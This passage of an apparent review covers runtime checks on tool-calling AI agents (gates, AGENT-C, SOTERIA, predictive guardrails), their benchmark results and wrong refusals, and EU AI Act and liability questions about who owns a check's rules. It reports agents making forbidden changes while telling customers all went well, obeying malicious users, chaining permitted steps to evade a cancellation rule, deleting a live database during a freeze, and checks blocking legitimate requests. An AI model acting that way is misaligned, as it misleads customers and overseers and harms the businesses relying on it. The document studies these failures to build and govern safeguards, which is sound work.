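### Fixed checks that raised the success rate

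*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a much better result with checks written as ordinary code, tested on the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the rules forbid. If an agent cancels a booking that doesn't qualify, it gets no error message and may tell the customer that all went well. Silent failures like this made up 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures.

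The researchers added four checks, which they call gates. Each one inspects the proposed call and the current database before a change goes through. The gates test whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before editing it. If a call fails, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

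The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over five attempts at each of 50 tasks. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In a repeat with 15 new attempts per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

Success increased because a forbidden change often ruined the final result. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules don't allow. The gate relied on the database instead of the customer's story, and agents with the gates handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while the comparison agents did so at most once in 16.

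This is the ordinary success rate, based on the final state of the database. An agent that made the right change without asking for consent would still count as successful, so the safe success rate may be lower. The agent also didn't always recover after a gate blocked an action. In another task, it kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates. Reddy and colleagues treat this as suggestive because they didn't repeat the experiment and the 95% interval for the improvement is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. But the gates stopped forbidden changes in 43 of that model's 250 runs, so a better model still needed them.

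### Making the agent choose again

When a call breaks a rule, AGENT-C has the model try again. With an open-weight model, it can go back to the part that broke it, such as one argument, and have the model write a different version. With a commercial model, it has to request a new call. If the retries run out, AGENT-C records an error and does not run the forbidden call.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. The metric they call utility is a safe success rate, because it counts only tasks completed without a violation.

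| Model | Retail, no guard | Retail, AGENT-C | Airline, no guard | Airline, AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

With AGENT-C, every model followed the specification in every run, including those on 34 extra tasks in which a malicious user tried to make the agent break the rules. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the malicious retail tasks.

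The full compliance shows that the enforcement worked, but not that the agent was useful. On ordinary airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always obeyed the specification and still failed more than half of the tasks. The improvement in safe success is more informative, and it was small for both commercial models.

Protection added less overhead with AGENT-C than in the verifier-tax study. With Qwen3-32B, AGENT-C increased the average time for an ordinary task by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

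### Checking a plan before the first call

SOTERIA tries to prevent the agent from getting stuck. A language model writes a plan as a flowchart, with conditions that determine which branch to follow. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that the plan meets each tool's requirements, can't reach a dead end, and obeys the rules on every branch. For example, it would reject a plan that cancels a booking without checking whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The model gets up to eight attempts to repair a faulty plan.

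As the agent works, the flowchart shrinks to the remaining steps. A separate monitor still checks every call, because the agent may depart from the plan and Dafny may not have proved all of it. If the monitor refuses a call, the agent can look at the flowchart for another way to continue.

He et al. compared SOTERIA with unguarded agents and several other systems, including AGENTSPEC, whose rules they used only to block calls. The table gives safe success rates on τ²-bench.

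| Model | Airline: no guard | Airline: AGENTSPEC | Airline: SOTERIA | Retail: no guard | Retail: AGENTSPEC | Retail: SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 26.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |

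SOTERIA had the best result for every model. AGENTSPEC's blocking helped three models on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, it reduced safe success slightly for three models and clearly for Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of Opus's improvement in retail had little to do with safety. Without the plan, which specified when to go ahead, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one.

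He and colleagues also added the parts of SOTERIA one at a time on the airline tasks. With a verified plan but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini had a safe success rate of 50% and Gemini 3 Flash 38%. Adding the monitor raised these to 60% and 62%. Gemini completed 62% of tasks with or without the monitor, but its successes were all safe only when the monitor was on. The monitor therefore mattered at least as much as the plan. They didn't test the same monitor without a plan, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the recovery depends on the plan.

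The margin over simpler blocking may also be smaller than the one in the table. The main results come from one attempt per task. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, with only three attempts to repair each plan, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AGENTSPEC 48.0%, and their 95% intervals overlapped. An unguarded agent averaged 35.2%.

On a third benchmark, of office and file-handling tasks, SOTERIA made Opus safer but less productive. Without protection, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With SOTERIA, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation. Planning was also expensive in the customer-service tests, because the system made a new plan at each turn. The average cost of an airline task with Opus rose from $0.32 to $0.80.

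None of this rules out a harmful combination of permitted steps. In one run without protection, an agent upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the airline's policy doesn't allow. But their formula for cancellations accepts any business-class booking, and their rules permit cabin changes. A shield enforcing those formulas would apparently allow the same workaround, provided the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade and checked that nobody had flown.

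### Replacing a bad action

The predictive guardrails of Pandya and colleagues supply a different action when they reject one. They judge an action by its later consequences, measured as a distance from failure. For each state s, let ℓ(s) be positive if the situation is safe and negative if it is a failure. The value of the current situation z is

V(z) = max over strategies of [ min over time ℓ(sₜ) ].

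The minimum is the closest the agent will come to failure under a given strategy, and the maximum is that value for the safest strategy. If V is negative, even the safest strategy ends in failure. Situations where V is zero or more correspond to a shield's winning region.

One of their examples is a shopping agent that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. Suppose that cost is €1,500, the balance is €2,000, and the agent wants to buy a €400 phone. The purchase would leave €1,600, a margin of €100. But if a €200 bill is due next week, the margin will fall to −€100 even if the agent buys nothing else. A check of today's balance would allow the purchase, but the predictive guardrail should reject it and choose a safer action, such as buying a cheaper phone.

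Pandya and colleagues tested their guardrails in simulated driving and online shopping, and found that the guardrails steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without reducing task performance. Because the guardrail is learned, it can misjudge an action or supply a bad replacement. A good replacement is also easier to find in driving, where braking is nearly always a sensible fallback, than in customer service, where no standard action can give a customer the refund they are entitled to.

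ProbGuard, another predictive system, uses past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule later. According to Dantas and colleagues, it warned of traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while agents still completed 80.4% of tasks. None of the studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed compared it with strict blocking on the same tasks.

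### How often checks stop harmless actions

A check that refuses legitimate requests can also lower the safe success rate. Reddy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they compared each refused call with the correct solution to the task and counted a refusal as wrong if the solution included that call. Their audit covered the four gates and a fifth that they left out of the main test.

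| What the gate checks | Refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a booking qualifies for cancellation | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Whether the agent read the record first | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 | 5% |
| Limits on basic economy tickets | 18 | 3 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | 100% |

In total, 63 of the 320 refusals (about one in five) were wrong. The baggage gate's refusals were almost always wrong, even though the gate was deterministic code. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Removing any other gate raised it slightly, even the passenger gate, which had made no wrong refusals. Some of these changes may be noise, but a correct refusal can also leave the agent stuck.

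The table doesn't give the share of all harmless calls that the gates stopped, which would require counting the harmless calls they allowed too. A company would want this share too, since a check with few wrong refusals per day may still block most customers who make an unusual but legitimate request.

Checks also add little where the tools already enforce the rules. In τ²-bench's retail domain, a forbidden request usually produces an error that the agent can respond to. When Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight retail tasks, successful attempts fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The difference could be chance, but they found a bug that had blocked corrected requests. The tools' own enforcement may help explain why AGENTSPEC did worse on retail tasks than on airline tasks.

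A judge model can do more damage. In Kamath and colleagues' retail test with Qwen3-32B, the judge model DynaGuard made the agent follow the rules more often but cut safe success from 25.5% to 9.6%. Part of the drop may come from wrong refusals, and the rest from agents failing to recover from correct ones. Even a correct shield can block harmless actions if it guards against the worst case, as the absolute shield did on the drone map.

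### Why the results differ

Comparisons within a single study are the best guide to the causes, because different studies can give very different figures on similar tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5% in Kamath and colleagues' unguarded retail test, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46.5% in He and colleagues'. The two studies used different benchmark versions, simulated customers and model settings.

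Formal checks generally did better than judged ones. On the retail tasks where DynaGuard lowered Qwen3-32B's safe success to 9.6%, AGENTSPEC raised it to 37.4% and AGENT-C to 53.3%. But on the airline tasks with the same model, AGENTSPEC did slightly better than AGENT-C, at 38.7% to 35.8%. As the baggage gate shows, a fixed rule is an advantage only if it is the right one.

Tracking the sequence of calls matters for some rules, such as those on consent, but a shield can tell whether a booking qualifies for cancellation just by checking the database. Reddy and colleagues' most useful gate did this, so a check on a single call can improve a long task if the system's records contain the relevant facts.

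The model's ability affects both how much a shield has to correct and how well the agent responds. AGENT-C raised Qwen3-32B's retail score by 28 percentage points but Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 4, because that model already followed most of the rules. SOTERIA's plans, by contrast, helped the strongest model more than the others in retail. A capable model may need few refusals and still benefit from being told which step to take next.

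Giving the agent a way to fix a faulty call probably helps too. When Kamath and colleagues let Qwen3-8B rewrite the faulty part of a call, its safe success rate in retail was 42.1%, compared with 36.5% when they only asked it to try again. An explanation alone may not be enough for a weak model, since the agents in the verifier-tax study also received one.

Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that agents struggle with refusals because they rarely encounter them in training, and that one error could then lead to another, with the total number of errors growing with the square of the task's length. The verifier-tax data don't show such a spiral at the level of a single step, since over 95% of rejection streaks ended after one rejection. A spiral might still develop over a whole conversation without being visible in these data.

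### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues grade evidence with GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels (high, moderate, low and very low). They rate the verifier-tax finding very low, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They gave it this rating because it comes from one study, in one kind of simulated environment, without confidence intervals for the main figures. They also rate as very low the finding that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in narrow domains. Only two claims have a higher rating, moderate, and both concern other matters.

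The rating for the verifier tax is fair, but the claim attached to it doesn't quite match what Sah and colleagues found. Dantas and colleagues say that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, but in Sah and colleagues' results that rate was already close to zero without a verifier. Dantas and colleagues also attribute the low rate to agents inventing identities after a refusal, but the John Doe lookup came from an agent that wasn't being blocked.

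Two other benchmarks give some support for a gap between safe actions and safe tasks. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety rules, although no system blocked its actions. In the other, an agent designed for safety came much closer to closing the gap. Dantas and colleagues treat both as context rather than replications. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, before Reddy and colleagues published the repeated airline result.

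A useful replication would give the same tasks to a weak model and a current one, and separately vary the check (none, a judge model or a formal shield) and what happens after a refusal (a bare rejection, an explanation, a rewritten call or a verified plan). People who hadn't written the shield's rules would label a sample of runs for violations and wrong refusals, so that the shield isn't scored only against its own specification. This would also reveal audit mistakes such as treating a customer's own booking number as invented.

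The 50 airline tasks are too few for this experiment. Detecting a rise in safe success from 40% to 50% with 80% probability takes about 385 independent tasks per condition, though fewer may be enough if every system attempts the same ones. Several laboratories should run the experiment, including on tools that resemble those of real companies. If a formal shield with bare rejections raised safe success about as much as one with a verified plan, companies could skip the planning. If only the plan helped, a gateway that just refuses calls would need a planner before anyone could rely on it to get tasks done safely.

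## Who is accountable for the specification

A customer has returned a camera to an online shop and is waiting for her €600 refund. A thief who knows her email address contacts the shop's AI agent, passes the email check and asks for the refund on a new gift card. The shop's written rule allows only existing gift cards, but the shield's formula omits the word "existing", as does the formula Kamath and colleagues printed. The shield therefore permits the refund, and the thief spends it.

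The shield did exactly what its specification required. At least five parties had some part in the loss:

| Party | Part in the loss | What they should have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its model proposed the refund | Whether it described the model's weaknesses accurately |
| Shield's maker | Its software dropped a word when translating the rule | How it checks translations, and what it told the shop about errors |
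| Shop | It chose the agent, the rule and the tests | Why nobody tested a refund to a new card |
| Employee who approved the rule | She accepted the formula | What she checked, and what she had the time and information to check |
| User | The thief committed fraud; the real customer did nothing wrong | The thief answers for the fraud, if anyone finds him |

The customer's contract is with the shop, so the shop probably still owes her €600. Whether the shop can recover the money from the shield's maker depends largely on their contract, and such contracts may favour the maker. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by an AI agent. The employee may owe her colleagues an explanation, in Kiener's sense, without deserving blame.

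### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a provider, who develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer, who uses it. A shop that assembles its own agent from a purchased model and gateway is both a provider and a deployer.

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a refund agent probably isn't one. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that classification depends on what a system is for and how people use it, so calling it "just a chatbot" doesn't settle the matter. The same agent could be low-risk when it answers employees' general questions and high-risk when it ranks job applicants.

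A smart insulin pump is a clearer case. A guide to human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses it as one of two running examples and raises the possibility that a faulty sensor could lead the AI to propose the wrong dose. Suppose the pump has a shield that caps each dose at ten units. The broken sensor reports high blood sugar, the AI proposes eight units, and the shield permits the dose because no rule requires the reading to be plausible. The refund rule has the same kind of gap, but this one can injure the patient.

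The provider's main duty before the sale is risk management. Article 9, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and test the system before selling it. This work continues throughout the system's life, using data from its operation. A broken sensor is foreseeable, so the pump's maker couldn't excuse the gap by pointing to a proof that the shield enforces the ten-unit cap. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable.

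Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think that the pump presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. AESIA adds that deployers should run acceptance tests to confirm that the system meets the Act's requirements for the process it supports.

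The shield's maker may be neither provider nor deployer. Article 25 covers this case by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, so a company that builds its shield from such a tool may have no supplier that is obliged to help it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

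A deployer can also become a provider, for instance by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The Act defines this roughly as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The pump's maker could plan for some changes by specifying which limits a hospital may adjust and by how much. A hospital that deleted the dose cap would probably take on the provider's duties.

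### When these duties begin

None of these duties applied yet in early December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation that postponed them. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as decisions on public benefits. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

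Systems already in use before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't obvious whether a new rule in a shield counts as a significant design change. If it does, a company with an older system has a reason to leave a bad rule alone. Otherwise, the company could replace every rule over several years without ever coming under the Act.

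Providers also lack official standards to work from. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the one on human oversight was still in development.

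### Whether a shield alone could satisfy Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A shield could plausibly count as a built-in measure because it reduces the risks to health and safety that the article addresses.

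But the article also lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

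A shield that runs with nobody watching it provides no human oversight, so it can't satisfy Article 14 on its own. In its guide, which isn't legally binding, AESIA similarly concludes that a human must be present "at some point in the process" and that final responsibility lies with people at the provider and the deployer.

A shield can help with the stop function by blocking every further tool call, but that might not leave the system in a safe state. If the shop's agent has paid a refund but hasn't yet recorded it, an employee who takes over may pay it again. An insulin pump that stops all delivery could endanger the patient. The specification therefore has to define a safe state for every point when someone might press the stop button, including which actions the system must still complete.

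Overrides are harder to reconcile with a strict shield. If the shield wrongly blocks a dose, a doctor needs another way to give it. Letting the doctor dismiss the limit on the pump would weaken the shield, as the alerts on infusion pumps suggest. Giving the dose by injection would keep the limit intact and still leave the decision to the doctor.

In Baum and colleagues' approach, a person inspects the agent's record and revises its rules. This comes closer to meeting Article 14 than a fixed shield does, but it would still need a way to stop the agent between inspections.

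### How to test compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight meets the Act's requirements. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the person in charge has received training. This is cheap, but a system can pass even if nobody could notice its mistakes.

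The alternative is an experiment in which the people in charge monitor the system for a set period, while researchers measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly choose which decisions to override. This tests what the Act is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies it afterwards.

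The position paper contains no experiment of its own, but its idea suits shields well. A tester could plant 20 wrongly permitted refunds in the log and count how many the reviewer finds. AESIA recommends a similar "forced error" mode, which checks whether users trust the system too much. But a small test gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who found 18 of the 20 might have a true detection rate as low as 68%, at the 95% confidence level.

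### Liability for a faulty rule

The AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't compensate the injured patient, though the revised Product Liability Directive might. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* treat software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers, but exclude free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

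Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product can therefore meet its own specification and still be defective. The pump's shield may enforce its cap perfectly, but the pump is defective if patients are entitled to expect it to detect a broken sensor. A correctness proof could help the manufacturer show that the fault lay elsewhere, but it isn't a defence against a claim that the rules were inadequate.

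The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component into the product and it caused the product's defect. A patient might therefore have a claim against both the pump's manufacturer and the shield's maker. The claim against the shield's maker is less clear if it supplied only a program for checking rules and the manufacturer wrote the rules. The program then worked as intended, and the defect seems to be in the manufacturer's rules. Courts have yet to decide such a case under the new directive.

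A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. A company that withholds its shield's logs from an injured patient who sues could lose the case for that reason.

None of this helps with the stolen refund because, as ActuIA explains, a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Contract law and national negligence rules therefore govern the €600. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reported in late October, in *Von der Leyen's centrist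 allies clash over AI liability rules*, that lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules.

### Who approves the limits in aviation

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes an arrangement close to a post-shield. A simple, trusted monitor bounds a complex function that engineers can't fully verify, such as a learned navigation program. If the program is about to leave its safe limits, the system switches to a simpler recovery function.

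The standard describes a method, so someone still has to choose the limits for each aircraft. The company seeking approval derives them from a safety assessment, and the aviation authority decides whether to accept that assessment. Manheim and Homewood give the example of the altitudes, speeds and weather in which pilots may use automatic flight guidance. The regulator approves an airliner's operating limits as part of its flight manual. In the EU, an operator who wants to fly a delivery drone over a city usually needs an authorization based on a risk assessment.

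Two organizations therefore have to agree on the limits before anyone flies, and the one that approves the limits doesn't profit from loosening them. The shop needs nobody's approval for its refund rule. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is a €600 loss, but the AI Act also lets providers assess their own systems for most uses on its high-risk list. Aviation keeps its own procedure under the amended Act, and most of the Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply directly to AI in products covered by aviation safety law.

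Copying this procedure for every tool-call shield would be impractical, because companies may need to change rules within hours. An outside body could instead approve the range within which a company may change them. A hospital could then lower a dose cap immediately but would need approval to raise it above a certain level.

### Who can settle a mistake in the requirement

Outside approval of a rule does not settle who decides what the rule should achieve. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that only the owner of a requirement can resolve a mistake in it. The article is about software that AI models write, defend and test, but the argument applies equally to shields because a safety proof, like an automatic check, takes the requirement as given.

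It might seem that a second model could review the rules instead. Ghanem shows how to measure whether such a review is independent. Let b be the chance that the first model makes a mistake on a given rule, and t the chance that the reviewer misses a mistake there. The share of rules with an undetected mistake is

P = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all rules and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if both models tend to fail on the same rules. Suppose the first model gets 10% of rules wrong, and the reviewer misses 20% of mistakes that somebody else has planted. If the two were independent, 2% of rules would contain an undetected mistake. But if the reviewer misses 60% of the first model's own mistakes, the figure is 6%, three times as high.

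There is some evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs from one specification. The programs often failed on the same cases, mainly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so using different models still helps.

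Even a fully independent reviewer can't resolve a question that the written rule leaves open. Suppose the thief adds his own gift card to the customer's account an hour before asking for the refund, and the rule doesn't say whether that counts as an "existing" card. Refusing recently added cards would stop the thief but annoy honest customers who have just added one. The shop has to choose, because it bears the consequences either way and is entitled to decide how it treats its customers.

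Ghanem's claim that owners are entitled to decide doesn't imply that they are usually right or that they discover the mistakes. Customers and fraud investigators will often notice a bad rule first. The law also limits what an owner may decide, since a shop can't write a rule that denies a refund guaranteed by consumer law. Within those limits the argument is persuasive, although Ghanem reports no new experiment and describes it as a design argument that depends on current law.

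### A record for the refund shield

An owner needs a written account of what the shield is for and how it could fail. Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven fields for documenting any method of control or oversight. A shop might complete it like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund shield |
|---|---|
| Name | Gateway check on every refund call |
| Time-scope and type | Set in advance; technical control |
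| Purpose and risks | Prevent refunds to strangers, to payment methods outside the written rule, and above the price paid |
| Human involvement | The head of payments approves rule changes; staff on duty can halt all refunds and handle blocked requests |
| Feasibility conditions | Every refund goes through the gateway; order records are correct; the account shows when each gift card was added |
| Failure modes | Gaps in the rule; impostors who know an email address; outdated records; other tools that pay out money, such as discount codes |
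| Review plan | Check a sample of permitted and blocked refunds every week; stage a fraud every quarter; review everything when the refund policy, tools or records change |

Completing the form could have prevented the theft. Whoever fills in the feasibility conditions has to list the records the shield needs in order to recognize an existing card. That person would probably have noticed that the formula didn't use any.

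The review plan has to cover changes in how people use the system as well as changes in its software. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes a passenger can take over. The plan fails if the owner uses the car to transport children. Similarly, a shield designed for camera refunds may be inadequate once the shop starts selling jewellery.

Manheim and Homewood also want companies to argue that their safeguards are sufficient for the risk, and to publish the documentation or have outsiders review it. Otherwise, they consider such claims indistinguishable from "safety-washing". They regard accountability as a further requirement that good oversight can support but doesn't guarantee. However, the form has no field for the person accountable for the shield. Koch's list for technical controls includes an owner and the evidence to keep, so a company could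 add those two items to the form.

### What the owner needs

Suppose the customer complains that her refund never arrived. The head of payments, who owns the rule, first has to find out what happened. Because the shield permitted this refund, the log needs to contain permitted calls as well as blocked calls and overrides, with the version of the rule that applied and the facts that the shield used.

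She then needs the earlier versions of the rule, and the name of whoever approved each one, to see whether "existing" was missing from the start or was dropped in an update. She can also replay last month's refunds under a corrected rule, which would reveal other thefts and show how many honest customers the new rule would have blocked. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if complaints arrive later.

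Finally, she must be able to act, because if only the vendor can change the formula, thieves may keep exploiting it until the next software release. She should be able to suspend refunds to gift cards that afternoon and correct the rule afterwards. A model may draft the new rule but not adopt it. Ghanem would always leave changes to a specification to a human, along with decisions to disable a safeguard or accept a remaining risk.

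Ghanem also recommends that the owner be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. A team whose managers reward it for fast refunds has a reason to loosen the rules. Staff who can override the shield should record why they do, and the company should compare how often they disagree with the system to how often it is wrong. Somebody who never overrides a system that makes mistakes probably isn't checking it. The company can also run drills to measure how long it takes to halt the agent.

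The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models applies a similar idea to model developers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A shop needs much less than this, but it can also give the people it makes responsible the resources they need.

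### Whether naming an owner creates a scapegoat

Critics can object that naming an owner mainly gives a company someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The head of payments may have approved 33 formulas in one afternoon, without training in logic, because her manager had already announced the launch.

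Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human only "to check a box" and aren't designed to respect that person's judgment. IAPP reports that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organizational chart. Such a chart doesn't show that the people named on it can change anything.

Aviation requires outside approval but still has this problem. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that a flight-control function had relied on a single sensor. US prosecutors charged one person, a former chief technical pilot, with misleading the regulator about that function. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

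The objection is right about owners who have no power, but companies should still name an owner, because without one everyone involved can more easily blame somebody else. Ghanem describes a case from 2025 in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor's chief executive answered for it publicly and had the authority to order the changes the company then made. It separated test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

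A company can check whether the specification's owner has real power before anything goes wrong. She should be able to delay the launch, halt the agent and have a rule changed without her manager's consent, and she should have used at least one of these powers, if only in a drill. The record should show when someone overrules her. If she asks for a database field showing when each gift card was added and the finance director refuses to pay for it, the finance director should answer for the thefts it would have prevented.

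The accountable employee has some legal protection because the AI Act's duties fall on the provider and the deployer, which are usually companies, but her employer can still dismiss her. A shop that rents its shield from a large vendor may be unable to give her enough authority, since nobody at the shop controls how the vendor translates or enforces rules. The shop then has to secure that authority by contract, including the right to inspect each formula and to switch off a tool immediately. If the vendor refuses, the shop can still use the shield for small refunds it can afford to lose, but it shouldn't make an employee answer for larger ones.
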